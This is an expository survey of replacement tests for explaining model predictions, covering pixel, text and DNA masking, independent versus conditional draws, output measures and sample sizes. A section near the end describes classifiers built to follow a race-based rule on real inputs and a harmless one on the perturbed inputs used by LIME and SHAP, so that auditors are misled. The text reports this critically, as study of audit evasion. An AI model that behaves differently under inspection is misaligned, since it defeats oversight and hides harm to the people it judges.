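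When several columns change at once, it matters whether their new values come from the same row. Suppose the tester replaces both age and years since leaving school. If both values come from one randomly chosen person, they will fit each other, though perhaps not the rest of the row. If they come from different people, they may also contradict each other. Covert and colleagues found that published methods use both approaches. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) still ignores the kept columns by default when replacing values, though it acknowledges that this can create unrealistic combinations. One alternative is to have a generative model produce replacements that fit the kept part.

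LIME is a popular tool that explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the outputs on altered inputs. When it changes a value in a column of categories, it draws any value except the original. This guarantees a change, but in a column with only two values the replacement is always the other one, so the original can be recovered exactly. Covert and colleagues therefore count this method, like blur, as incomplete removal.

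### Swapping and blending

So far, each component has been either kept or replaced. A mask value between 0 and 1 instead blends the old value with the new one. Blending makes it easier to search for a mask, because an optimiser can adjust a continuous mask in small steps. However, a mask value of 0.5 does not mean that half of the information has gone.

Consider blending with a constant grey of 0.5. With m = 0.5, a dark pixel of 0.2 becomes 0.35 and a light pixel of 0.8 becomes 0.65. The contrast has halved, but every shape in the picture is still visible. In fact no information has gone at all, since anyone who knows m and the grey value c can recover the original exactly:

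xᵢ = (x̃ᵢ − m · c) / (1 − m).

This works for every m below 1. At m = 0.9 the two pixels become 0.47 and 0.53, so the pattern is faint but still present.

Random noise makes exact recovery impossible, but large patterns remain easy to detect. Uniform noise between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of about 0.29, which blending at m = 0.5 halves to 0.14. The dark and light pixels now differ by 0.3 on average, only about twice the noise. Averaging over a region of 100 pixels reduces the noise to about 0.014, so a dark region is easy to tell from a light one. Image networks can do this averaging because they combine information from many pixels.

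*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* fades photographs in from black and records the score that Inception V4, an ImageNet classifier, gives to the correct class. The score rises quickly at first, then levels off while the image is still mostly black. The network relies on the pixels, since it can't recognise the object in a fully black image, but over most of the range, fading them hardly changes the score.

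This makes the average of a mask ambiguous. Replacing half of the pixels completely and fading all of them halfway both give an average of 0.5, but only the first removes any pixels completely. The mask network of Grimm and colleagues ends in a function whose values lie strictly between 0 and 1, so in principle it never replaces a component completely. Before claiming that a component is replaceable, a tester should therefore round the mask to zeros and ones and run the model again. Some methods use partial replacement deliberately. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) fades parts of an image towards black by random amounts and examines how the output varies. This is a good way to study the model's response to fading, which differs from its response to removal.

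With real photographs as noise, a blend is a double exposure, and the model may recognise either picture in it.

### Text

Words can't be blended directly. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Two embeddings can be averaged, but the result usually doesn't correspond to any token.

Deleting a word moves all the later ones forward, so the model's output may change because of the new positions. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) avoids this by leaving the word in place and altering the attention mechanism so that no position can attend to it. This requires access to the model's internals. Replacing the word with a padding token, which is normally used to fill short texts up to a common length, requires access only to the input. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) does this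 for questions about images. For the images themselves, it changes the pixels and has the model encode the image again, which matters because the encoder may already have spread information from one patch to others.

A third option is a mask token, a special symbol that stands for a hidden word. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces words in prompts with such a token, turning "a green hand" into "a [MASK] hand", and holds that this cancels the word's meaning without creating unnatural inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that this depends on how the model was trained. Its own model learned by filling in masked words, so it learned to treat the token as a lack of information. Most language models learn by predicting the next word instead, so a padding token or an embedding of zeros is just an unfamiliar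 input to them.

The second view seems right, because a symbol is neutral only if the model has learned to treat it that way. But this view also limits what that paper can claim for its own method, which computes integrated gradients along a path from the mask token's embedding to the real word's. The paper describes the whole path as familiar to the model, although ordinary masking gives the model only the two endpoints and not the blends between them.

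When a model takes word counts as input, replacing some of them with counts from real examples can test whether the model relies on a word being absent. Zeros can't test this, because an absent word already has a count of zero. Grimm and colleagues used bootstrapped noise, which is resampled from real examples, to fit masks to single news articles. This noise can add words that the article lacks.

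### DNA

DNA sequences are strings of the bases A, C, G and T. Models that take them as input often predict where proteins will bind, which depends partly on short patterns called motifs. None of the four bases means "nothing here", so a tester has to build a neutral sequence.

Many datasets use the letter N for an unknown base, and *TSPTFBS 2.0* (2023) uses it as a constant replacement. It overwrites a window of ten bases with N, records the prediction, moves the window one base and repeats. This is a one-dimensional version of the sliding grey square, and it has the same weakness if long runs of N were rare in the training data.

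Shuffling suits DNA better than it suits most data, because the tester can decide precisely what to preserve. A plain shuffle keeps only the number of each base, while a dinucleotide shuffle also keeps the number of each adjacent pair. For example, a dinucleotide shuffle can turn ACAGAT into AGACAT, which has the same pairs (AC, CA, AG, GA and AT) but lacks the motif CAG. A model that only counts pairs would give the same output for both sequences. *ETNet* uses dinucleotide shuffles as reference sequences because they break up motifs while keeping the local composition.

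Comparing the two shuffles is more informative than using either alone. According to *CAKR* (2025), a sharp drop in performance under the dinucleotide shuffle means the method was using more than adjacent pairs, and if performance is still well above that under the plain shuffle, the pairs account for part of the method's success.

A replacement can preserve even longer pieces of the input. *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition* (2026) rearranges sequences so that the count of every six-letter word stays the same. Any change in the output must then come from the order of these words. Some sequences have no other arrangement with the same counts, so the study leaves them unchanged and keeps track of them. Tracking them matters because an unaltered input always gives an unaltered output, which could be mistaken for evidence that order doesn't matter.

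*Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development* instead uses the model to choose the most neutral base at each position in a motif. It uses a method called DeepLIFT to estimate how much each possible base would contribute at that position, then puts in the one whose contribution is closest to zero. If the estimates are inaccurate, the replacement may not be neutral.

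Researchers also run the test in reverse by inserting a motif into a background sequence that lacks it. If the model's output changes, the motif has an effect even without its usual surroundings. *inMOTIFin* generates such background sequences with a chosen proportion of G and C.

### Eleven replacements compared

Picard and colleagues made the most direct comparison of replacements for removed pixels. They were studying attribution methods, which score each pixel by its importance to a prediction. Two popular tests of these methods use the scores to decide which pixels to replace first.

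The deletion test starts with the original image and replaces pixels in order, from the most important to the least. At each step it records the network's score for the predicted class, before conversion to a probability, then adds up these scores. A good method makes the score fall early, so a low total is better. The insertion test starts with an image made entirely of the replacement and restores the most important pixels first, so a high total is better.

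The eleven replacements were:

- five flat colours: zero, a random colour, the dataset's mean colour, its median colour, and the mean colour of the image itself
- two kinds of noise: uniform and normal
- two shuffles: one across the whole image and one within a small area
- two scrambles of the waves that add up to form the image: one mixes up their strengths and the other their positions.

Across 14,000 explanations of a ResNet50's predictions, the ranking of methods under the deletion test depended heavily on what replaced the removed parts. A method could appear to be among the best with one replacement and mediocre with another. Rankings were similarly unstable for a vision transformer, a newer type of image network. Subtracting the deletion total from the insertion total, which earlier work had proposed as a remedy, did not solve the problem.

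The insertion test begins with an image that contains nothing natural. Picard and colleagues found that 80% of its total score came from images far from the training data, whereas 80% of the deletion test's total came from images mostly close to the data. The insertion test therefore gives high scores mainly to methods that quickly bring the image closer to the training data. Its rankings were fairly stable on the ResNet50, which made it look better at first, but that stability doesn't show that it measures what it should.

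Their theoretical result generalizes the example with weights 3 and 1. They conclude that the best attribution methods rank components by weight times value when components are zeroed, and by weight alone when noise is added. The claim about noise needs correcting, because noise between 0 and 1 raises the output when the weights are positive, and a lower output is better in the deletion test. In the example, disturbing x₁ first gives average outputs of 3.8 and then 4.3, which total 8.1. Disturbing x₂ first gives 2.8 and then 4.3, which total 7.1, so the component with the smaller weight should go first. Ranking by weight is right if one measures the size of the change, as in the example, but not if one measures how far the output falls. Their main conclusion still holds, because the best order in general depends on the replacement.

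### Removing information without leaving the data

Picard and colleagues argue that a good replacement should remove information while keeping the image similar to the images the network was trained on. They measured both while gradually replacing each image.

To test whether the network still detected anything informative in the altered image, they tracked the overall strength of its class scores, reasoning that these should be weak if it detected nothing. To test whether the image was unusual for that particular network, they measured the distance between the network's internal representation of it and the nearest representation of a real image. This distance need not match how odd the image looks to a person.

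None of the eleven replacements met both requirements. Those that removed more information also pushed the images further from the data.

They also gave the network an image made only of the replacement, a test that is easy to repeat. If the replacement contained no evidence for any class, all classes should get nearly equal scores. They tried eight replacements on a ResNet50, and the network confidently predicted some class for most of them. A person sees a grey rectangle as something hiding the picture, but the network processes it as part of the picture, so it can count as evidence.

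Evidence from the replacement patch can distort the result in either direction. Suppose a dog's face contributes 4 points to the score for "dog". If the patch that covers it contributes nothing, the score falls by 4, which is correct. If the patch looks slightly dog-like and contributes 3, the score falls by only 1 and the face seems almost replaceable. If the patch counts against "dog" and contributes −3, the score falls by 7 and the face seems more important than it is.

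As a remedy, Picard and colleagues construct a blank for each network. They search for an image that makes every value entering the network's last layer zero, so that the final scores come only from that layer's fixed offsets. To keep the image reasonably natural, they describe it as a sum of waves, fix the strength of each wave at its average in the dataset, and let the search adjust only the positions. If r stands for the fixed strengths, φ for the positions, f for the network up to its last layer and 𝓕⁻¹ for the step that adds the waves up into an image, the search is for

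φ* = argmin ‖ f( 𝓕⁻¹(r · e^{iφ}) ) ‖².

The resulting images removed information more effectively than the other replacements while staying closer to the data. They also looked very different from one network to another, which fits the idea that no image is blank for all networks.

The evidence for this remedy is somewhat circular, because a search that drives a network's internal values to zero will do well on a measure based on the strength of the network's scores. Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the search may also fail to reach the best solution. In addition, the search makes the image neutral only as a whole. A replacement test usually pastes in just part of that image, surrounded by the kept pixels, and that part may not be neutral there.

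## Drawing replacements independently or to fit the rest of the input

Shuffling a column can produce rows that describe impossible people, such as a twenty-year-old who left school forty years ago, because the new values don't depend on the rest of the row. A tester can avoid this by drawing replacements that fit the unchanged values.

*Independent replacement* draws new values for the replaced components R from their overall distribution, p(x_R), ignoring the values of the kept components K. *Conditional replacement* draws them from p(x_R | x_K), the distribution among inputs that share the kept values, so it never combines values that cannot occur together. Papers also call independent draws "marginal" or "interventional", and conditional draws "observational" or "on-manifold". The two methods are equivalent if R and K are statistically independent. Otherwise they can lead to opposite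 conclusions about what the model relies on, and researchers have argued since about 2019 over which one to use.

### Two thermometers

Let x₁ and x₂ be the readings of two thermometers that hang side by side, scaled so that each follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). Their correlation is 0.95. On an unusually hot day both read 2, so x = (2, 2).

The model F(x) = x₂ uses only one of the thermometers. The tester keeps x₁ and replaces x₂. An independent draw comes from N(0, 1), whatever x₁ is. A conditional draw comes from

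x₂ | x₁ ~ N(0.95 · x₁, 1 − 0.95²) = N(1.9, 0.0975).

Adding the squared shift in the average to the variance gives the distortion:

- independent: (0 − 2)² + 1 = 5
- conditional: (1.9 − 2)² + 0.0975 = 0.1075.

With a tolerance of 1, the independent test correctly shows that F relies on x₂, but the conditional test classifies x₂ as replaceable even though it is the only input F uses. This happens because the kept x₁ contains nearly all the information in x₂, so a replacement drawn to fit x₁ is close to the original x₂.

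Now let G(x) equal x₂, plus 10 whenever |x₁ − x₂| > 1.5. The difference between the two readings has a standard deviation of only 0.32, so a gap that large occurs in about two in a million real inputs. If we hold x₂ at 2 and replace x₁ with independent draws, G adds the 10 whenever the new x₁ is below 0.5 or above 3.5, which happens 69% of the time. With conditional draws, this happens about four times in a million.

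| Model | Replaced | Distortion, independent | Distortion, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | x₁ | 0 | 0 |
| F | x₂ | 5 | 0.1075 |
| G | x₁ | about 69 | about 0.0004 |

The independent test correctly shows that G depends on x₁. But this dependence almost never affects an output in actual use, so a tester who reported a distortion of 69 without comment would badly mislead whoever runs the model.

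### The case for independent draws

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that independent draws are correct in principle and not merely convenient. They separate the features of a real object from the numbers that someone feeds into the model. Normally the two are equal. A tester can feed in a different number, though, and this changes neither the object nor the model's other inputs. In the notation of Judea Pearl, who developed a calculus for reasoning about causes, do(X_K = x_K) means setting those inputs by hand. The expected output is then

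E[F(X) | do(X_K = x_K)] = E[F(x_K, X_R)],

where X_R follows its ordinary distribution. Seeing one thermometer read 2 is evidence about the other one. Typing a 2 into the model is not, so the values of the other inputs should not shift in response. The argument needs no knowledge of how the real features influence each other, because the only causal claim in it is that the inputs determine the output. The replaced inputs still keep their usual relations among themselves. Only the link between R and K is cut.

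Janzing and colleagues directed this argument at the theory behind SHAP, which explains predictions with Shapley values, a concept from game theory. To compute a component's Shapley value, the tester starts with every component removed, restores them one at a time, records how much restoring that component changes the expected output, and averages over all possible orders. The 2017 paper that introduced SHAP defined the expected output with conditional draws and used independent draws as an approximation. According to Janzing and colleagues, the definition itself should have used independent draws, so trying to improve SHAP with better conditional draws would make it worse.

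In the thermometer example with conditional draws, restoring x₁ first raises the expected output of F from 0 to 1.9, and restoring it second adds nothing, for an average of 0.95. Restoring x₂ adds 2 when it comes first and 0.1 when it comes second, for an average of 1.05. Conditional draws therefore give x₁ almost half of the credit even though F never reads it, while independent draws give it none.

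The same thing happens with real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using records of about 25,000 Americans. Conditional Shapley values attributed part of the prediction to body mass index, although it was not one of the model's inputs.

A plain replacement test can't go wrong in quite this way, because replacing an unused component alone never changes the output. The error instead concerns the components that are kept. {x₁} looks like a sufficient set for F, which holds for the data but not for the model.

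Rozenfeld (2024) shows in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* that, for two correlated features, the conditional Shapley values are the average of the values from two causal accounts, one in which x₁ drives x₂ and one in which x₂ drives x₁. Both accounts can be false, as when the weather drives the readings of two thermometers, so Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional approach treats correlation as causation and is unsound. On this view, drawing replacements independently has only practical problems, caused by sparse data and models that extrapolate poorly.

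The criticism is right if someone reads conditional scores as causal effects. It is weaker against a reader who treats them as a measure of information, which is how their defenders describe them. The description "practical" also does little to help a tester who has a finished model like G and can neither retrain it nor collect more data.

Janzing and colleagues' experiments don't settle the matter either. They used linear models, defined a feature's correct score as its coefficient times its value's distance from the mean, and found that independent draws came closer to that score. But for a linear model, Shapley values computed with independent draws equal that score apart from sampling error, so the benchmark favors independent draws by construction.

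### The case for staying near the data

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) starts from the weak point of the causal argument. An intervention is informative only if the system behaves in an orderly way under it, and nothing in training makes a model behave that way on spliced inputs.

They built a test case where the correct explanation was known. Each row had twenty features, all noisy readings of one hidden value, 0 or 1. In 1% of the rows, the first five features followed the opposite value instead, and an outlier detector learned to find these rows with 100% accuracy. A correct explanation of why such a row is an outlier must therefore give those five features the five highest scores. With independent draws, a quarter of the explanations failed to do this at very low noise, and two thirds failed at the highest noise level. Explanations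 based on conditional draws failed far less often.

The cause was simple. Splicing together a row whose hidden value is 0 and one whose hidden value is 1 produces a row that contradicts itself, and the detector duly flags it. The test was manufacturing outliers and then explaining them. (The conditional draws had an advantage that real tests lack, since Frye and colleagues had generated the data themselves and could sample from the exact distribution.)

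Their other argument is that a developer could exploit independent draws to hide something about a model. When features are tightly related, many different formulas give identical outputs on all real data, as x₁ and x₂ would if the thermometers always agreed. Conditional draws give all of these models the same explanation, but independent draws may not. Frye and colleagues trained a network on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when the value for sex is swapped. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of people and was just as accurate. Its independent Shapley value for sex fell to zero, while the conditional value hardly changed.

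A defender of independent draws can accept all of these results and still reject the conclusion. The penalty taught the network to stop using the sex column, so a score of zero is correct. Any remaining disparity comes through other columns related to sex, much as a hiring score can reward height. That disparity is a serious finding about the network's decisions, but it is separate from whether the network uses the sex column. Giving the two networks identical explanations also has a drawback. If they are used on data where sex and those other columns are related differently, they may no longer agree, and conditional draws from the old data don't reveal this risk.

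Chen and colleagues tried to reconcile the two approaches by arguing that the choice depends on the purpose. In one of their two main cases, a bank rejects a loan and the applicant wants to know what to change. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set up to ten of the top-ranked ones to their averages. The independent ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much faster. Their model was a logistic regression, so a feature's independent score equals the change in log odds from setting that feature to its average. That made the result nearly guaranteed, but this change is still what the applicant cares about.

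Chen and colleagues' other case concerns a scientist looking for the genes behind a drug response. They took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one gene from a group of similar ones and drop the rest. Conditional scores identified more of the 40 than independent scores did, because they also credited genes that the lasso had dropped. But the elastic net, another linear model, spreads its weights over similar genes. Independent scores on that model did about as well, and fitting it took seconds, whereas the conditional scores took six hours of preparation. So even a scientist who cares only about the data may do better by fitting a different model than by drawing replacements conditionally.

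### Making replacements that fit

Independent draws are easy to make by copying the values from a random row or photograph. Conditional draws require knowing how the components depend on each other, which the tester usually has to estimate.

If a table has only a few yes-or-no columns, one can find real rows that match the kept values exactly and copy the other values from one of them. Frye and colleagues did this for a table of ten such columns. In a table with more columns, the only match is often the original row, so the replacement changes nothing and every component looks replaceable.

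If the data follow a multivariate normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, an exact formula exists. The replaced components are again normal, with

mean μ_R + Σ_RK Σ_KK⁻¹ (x_K − μ_K) and covariance Σ_RR − Σ_RK Σ_KK⁻¹ Σ_KR.

For the thermometers, this gives the mean of 1.9 and variance of 0.0975 used above. For other data, one can weight each real row by how close it is to the kept values. Janzing and colleagues note that this works in low dimensions, but that conditional distributions are hard to approximate well in higher dimensions.

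For images, *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) relies on the fact that a pixel depends most on the pixels around it. To replace a 10 × 10 pixel patch, the researchers applied the normal formula within a surrounding 14 × 14 patch and drew the inner pixels to fit the border. For comparison, they also pasted in the same patch from other photographs. The conditional draws gave maps that concentrated more on the object, while the pasted patches gave high scores to pixels that were already predictable from their neighbours.

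Zintgraf and colleagues considered this an improvement, and they described its drawback accurately. Under conditional draws, a pixel scores highly only if it matters to the prediction and is hard to guess from its surroundings. The thermometer x₂ meets only one of these conditions.

A thin border can be used to continue a texture but contains no information about the rest of the scene. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) therefore used neural networks trained to complete photographs. They removed pixels at random from 1,000 images, filled the gaps in several ways and recorded the probability of the correct label. The probability stayed much higher with the learned fillers than with grey, blur or noise. Maps made with their strongest filler also had the smallest share of highlighted area outside the object. A different measure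 compares a box drawn around the highlighted area with a box drawn by a person. On that measure, the same filler had an error rate of 57.0%, against 46.7% for averaging the surrounding pixels. Chang and colleagues argue that such boxes are a poor measure because a compact explanation need not cover the whole object.

Recovery of the correct label is harder to interpret than it seems. Suppose the tester covers a dog's face and the filler uses the body and collar to paint in another dog's face. The image looks natural and the classifier still labels it "dog", so the replacement succeeds if judged by realism. Janzing and colleagues' standard would count it as the F error again, because the face appears replaceable even though the filler has just put one back.

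For text, a language model can supply the replacements. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, studied classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative. Replacing a comma in "It's also, clearly, great fun" with a padding token lowered the probability of "positive" from 0.979 to 0.890, although the comma has no bearing on the sentiment. Kim and colleagues used BERT, a language model trained to guess hidden words, to estimate how probable each token was in that position. They ran the classifier with every candidate whose probability was above 1 in 100,000 and averaged the results, weighted by those probabilities. With this method, words that people had labelled neutral had an average importance score of 0.053, compared with 0.175 when padding replaced them.

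The method fills several gaps one after another, but BERT was trained on sentences with only some of their words hidden. Kim and colleagues stopped their main comparison after replacing 20% of the tokens, because the guesses get worse beyond that point. This limit is awkward when the aim is to replace most of an input.

### Errors from the filling model

The result of a conditional test depends on both the model under study and the model that fills the gaps. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their results can be no better than the filling model's approximation of the conditional distribution.

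Frye and colleagues measured this on the table with ten yes-or-no columns, where exact matching gave the best achievable result. The mean squared error in predicting the model's output from a subset of the columns was 0.0634 with independent draws and 0.0436 with exact conditional draws. A generative network that had learned the conditional distribution reached 0.0536, which closes only about half the gap.

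They came much closer, at 0.0441, by training a network to predict the model's average output from the kept columns, without drawing any replacements. This also needed about a tenth as many runs of the model. The drawback for replacement tests is that an average leaves out the variance that the distortion includes.

Suppose the filler for the thermometers has learned a correlation of 0.8 instead of 0.95. Its draws at x = (2, 2) then have a mean of 1.6 and a variance of 0.36. Replacing x₂ in F gives a distortion of 0.52 instead of 0.1075. Replacing x₁ in G triggers the jump in about 3.4% of draws instead of four in a million, so the distortion is 3.4 instead of 0.0004. This moderate error in the filler is enough to bring the artificial reliance back above a tolerance of 1.

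Fillers can also vary too little. One of the networks in Chang and colleagues worked better when it supplied its average guess than random samples. For the thermometers, the average guess is always 1.9. Using it removes all the variance, so F's distortion is 0.01, less than a tenth of the correct conditional value.

Generative models have improved greatly since these studies, but this helps with only one of the two errors. A filler that models the data better makes the jump in G rarer, but it also restores the missing x₂ more accurately, which makes F's only input look even more replaceable.

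### Models that recognise the test

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a developer can also deliberately make a model behave differently on odd inputs. The altered rows that LIME and SHAP generate are easy to tell apart from real ones, so they built classifiers that follow a discriminatory rule on inputs that look real and a harmless rule on inputs that look altered. The classifiers therefore apply the discriminatory rule to real people, while an auditor who relies on altered inputs mostly sees the harmless one.

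On the COMPAS data, the discriminatory rule used only race, and the harmless rule used an irrelevant column. That column replaced race as the most important feature in every LIME explanation of the test cases. Against SHAP, the deception removed race from first place in 84% of cases. The classifier built to fool SHAP also followed the discriminatory rule on only 91% of real cases, while the one built to fool LIME followed it on all of them. A classifier designed to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so running more than one kind of test gives some protection. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against such attacks.

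Independent draws correctly showed that the census network had stopped using the sex column, but they fail to reveal that the deceptive classifiers in Slack and colleagues use race in nearly every real decision. An unchanged output on unnatural inputs is weak evidence of how the model behaves on natural inputs, even after thousands of draws.

Conditional draws make this trick harder, because a classifier can't switch rules on altered rows if it can't distinguish them from real ones. This protection depends on how realistic the replacements are. It also fails when the other columns nearly determine race, because the conditional draw then almost always returns the original value, and a rule based only on race appears not to rely on race.

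### Which question each draw answers

Later work has mostly tried to establish when the disagreement matters. Raskutti and colleagues prove that functional and conditional statistical irrelevance coincide under certain conditions, chiefly that the outcome is an exact function of the features and that the other components don't fully determine x_j. If the outcome is the model's own output, the first condition holds automatically, and the only remaining concern is redundancy. The thermometer example is consistent with this. At a correlation of 0.95, the conditional distortion for F is small but not zero, so a tester with a strict enough tolerance would still detect the reliance. At a correlation of 1, the distortion would be zero and the test would miss the reliance at any tolerance.

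Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, warn against the opposite mistake of reading too much into an intervention. Raising ice-cream sales in a model's input may raise the number of drownings it predicts, even though ice cream doesn't cause drowning. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the features whose change shifts the output on average are exactly the direct causes of the real outcome. The inputs must include all of the outcome's direct causes and none of its consequences, the model must reproduce the probabilities in the data exactly, and the statistical dependences in the data must match the causal structure. If some causes are unmeasured, false positives are possible. The causal argument for independent draws therefore applies to causes of the model's output, and few real datasets would support extending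 it to causes of the real outcome.

Sarpong and Commey say independent draws suit debugging and finding out how a model works, while conditional draws suit measuring predictive importance under the observed data. They also mention a compromise from the literature that computes the independent quantity but uses only completions near the data. This compromise would remove the jump in G. Whether it helps with F depends on how far a completion may be from the kept values, which the tester has to choose.

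Running both tests takes little extra work once a filler exists, but a disagreement between them is ambiguous. F with x₂ replaced and G with x₁ replaced both show a large distortion under independent draws and a small one under conditional draws. This happens in F because x₂ is redundant, and in G because the model misbehaves on unnatural inputs. To tell these cases apart, the tester can record how far each conditional draw moves the component and compare that with the change in the output. At x = (2, 2), the typical move is 0.33 in both cases. F's output moves by exactly as much as x₂ does, while G's output almost never responds to x₁.

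Independent replacement measures how the output would change if one part of the input changed and the rest stayed the same. It suits cases where a thermometer may break, a column may arrive corrupted, or an applicant can alter one entry on a form. To measure how much the output varies among realistic inputs that share the kept part, the replacements must be conditional. For example, an auditor who suspects that a lender's model discriminates by sex through other columns can keep only the applicant's sex, draw everything else to fit it, and compare the average scores for men and women.

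## Measuring the change in output and deciding whether it matters

After running the model on the original and altered inputs, the tester has to express the difference between the two outputs as one number and decide whether that number is large enough to matter. A different choice at either step can reverse the conclusion about whether the model relies on the replaced part.

### What each output measure misses

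A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. The probability of token i is e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ), where zᵢ is the logit of token i. Suppose only three words can follow the prompt "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". The table shows an original output and three invented examples of the output after parts of the prompt are replaced.

| Output | Logits of "Mary", "John", "the" | Top word | Probability of "Mary" | Logit difference, "Mary" minus "John" | KL divergence |
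|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, 1, 0 | Mary | 0.84 | 2 | 0 |
| A | 1.5, 1, 0 | Mary | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| B | −1, −3, 0 | the | 0.26 | 2 | 1.01 |
| C | 3, 0, 1 | Mary | 0.84 | 3 | 0.07 |

In A, "Mary" becomes much less probable but remains the top word, so a tester who records only the top word sees no change. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that all-or-nothing measures can also overstate a part's importance. If many parts each contribute a little, the one that happens to push the output over the threshold looks like the only one that matters.

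The probability of "Mary" misses C, in which the other two words trade places. Probability also responds unevenly to changes in the logits. Heimersheim and Nanda estimate that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Probability also can't fall below zero, which caused a miss in Zhang and Nanda's *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023). They gave GPT-2 small, an early language model, corrupted versions of prompts like the one above, then restored one attention head (a unit of the attention mechanism) at a time. Earlier work had found two heads that push against the right name. The corrupted prompts had already reduced the right name's probability to 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least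 two standard deviations from the mean, which here meant −0.027 or lower. One harmful head scored −0.022 and went undetected. The logit difference, which has no lower limit, revealed both.

The logit difference in turn misses B, where both names lose 4 points and "the" becomes the top prediction. Zhang and Nanda consider this an advantage because they want to find the parts that distinguish between the names and exclude those that promote names in general. But it is a serious gap for a tester who wants to know whether the model uses a component at all.

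The KL divergence compares all the probabilities at once. It is Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), where the pᵢ are the original probabilities and the qᵢ are the altered ones, and it is above zero in all three rows. However, it also counts changes that don't matter, and it has no upper limit, so a few extreme draws can dominate an average.

Squared distance, the usual choice for a single score, gives large changes extra weight. A change of 0.1 counts as 0.01, so ten such changes add up to 0.1, a tenth of what a single change of 1 contributes.

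Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using several measures, since calculating them takes little compute compared with running the model, and they trust the logit difference most when the measures disagree. The logit difference suits their aim of tracing one behaviour through a network. But a claim that the model ignores a component is about the model's entire output, so testing it requires a measure that covers the entire output.

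### Measuring each change before averaging

Comparing average outputs misses changes that cancel out. If random replacements change a classifier's score from 0.5 to either 0 or 1 with equal probability, the mean is still 0.5, but the expected squared change is 0.25.

With squared differences, the distortion is the squared shift in the average output (the squared bias) plus the variance. This follows from writing the change as (F(x̃) − μ) + (μ − F(x)), where μ is the average altered output, and squaring it. The cross term averages to zero because F(x̃) − μ does. In the example, the bias is zero and the variance is 0.25.

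*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) uses the same split, with every term multiplied by ½. In the abstract, a set of features is relevant if the expected score stays nearly constant when the other features are random. By that wording, the classifier in the example would need none of the replaced features. The formal definition avoids this problem because it squares the change in score before averaging, which gives a distortion of 0.125.

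It helps to report bias and variance separately. A score that drops from 0.5 to 0.2 on every draw has a distortion of 0.09, all of it bias. A score that lands on 0.2 or 0.8 with equal chance has the same distortion, all of it variance. If the model is deterministic, variance proves that the output depends on the replaced values, because nothing else differs between draws. Pure bias is more ambiguous, since the model may be responding to the loss of the original values or to the presence of any noise. A constant replacement always gives pure bias, so a tester who uses one can't make this comparison.

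### Setting a tolerance

The best guide to the tolerance ε is how people will use the output. If a lender approves every score above 0.6, an applicant whose score drops from 0.9 to 0.7 is still approved. In a case like this, the tester can set the distance to 1 if the decision reverses and 0 otherwise, which makes ε the acceptable share of reversals.

A tolerance for squared distances is harder to interpret, because a distortion of 0.01 could mean a change of 0.1 on every draw or a change of 1 on one draw in a hundred. By Markov's inequality, the share of draws that move the output by t or more is at most D(R)/t². With a distortion of 0.01, at most 4% of draws can move the output by 0.5 or more.

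Published definitions of distortion also use different constants. Macdonald and colleagues halve the squared change, while *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) multiplies it by 100. A distortion of 0.5 therefore corresponds to an average squared change of 1 in the earlier paper and 0.005 in the later one.

To avoid committing to a single tolerance, Macdonald and colleagues propose finding the smallest adequate kept set for each value of ε and plotting its size. Finding those sets is itself a hard problem. By contrast, a cutoff such as Zhang and Nanda's two standard deviations picks out components that are unusual compared with the rest, so it would detect none if all components mattered equally.

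### How many draws are enough

The tester can't compute the expectation in D(R) exactly and has to estimate it from a sample. If the distance always lies between 0 and 1 and the draws are independent, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient number of draws:

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2h²),

where h is the largest acceptable error in the estimate and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. For an error of 0.05 with 95% confidence, this is ln(40) / 0.005 = 737.8, or 738 draws. The number doesn't depend on the size of the model or of the input.

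Increasing the precision takes many more draws than increasing the confidence. Raising the confidence to 99% takes 1,060 draws, while reducing the error to 0.01 takes 18,445. Testing 100 components with 95% confidence in all the estimates together takes 1,659 draws per component.

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, so fewer draws than it requires are often enough. The 2021 paper used 64 draws, for which the inequality guarantees an error of at most 0.17 at 95% confidence. If the distances had a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error would be 0.1/√64, or about 0.013. However, if rare, large changes are missing from the sample, the measured spread will be misleadingly small.

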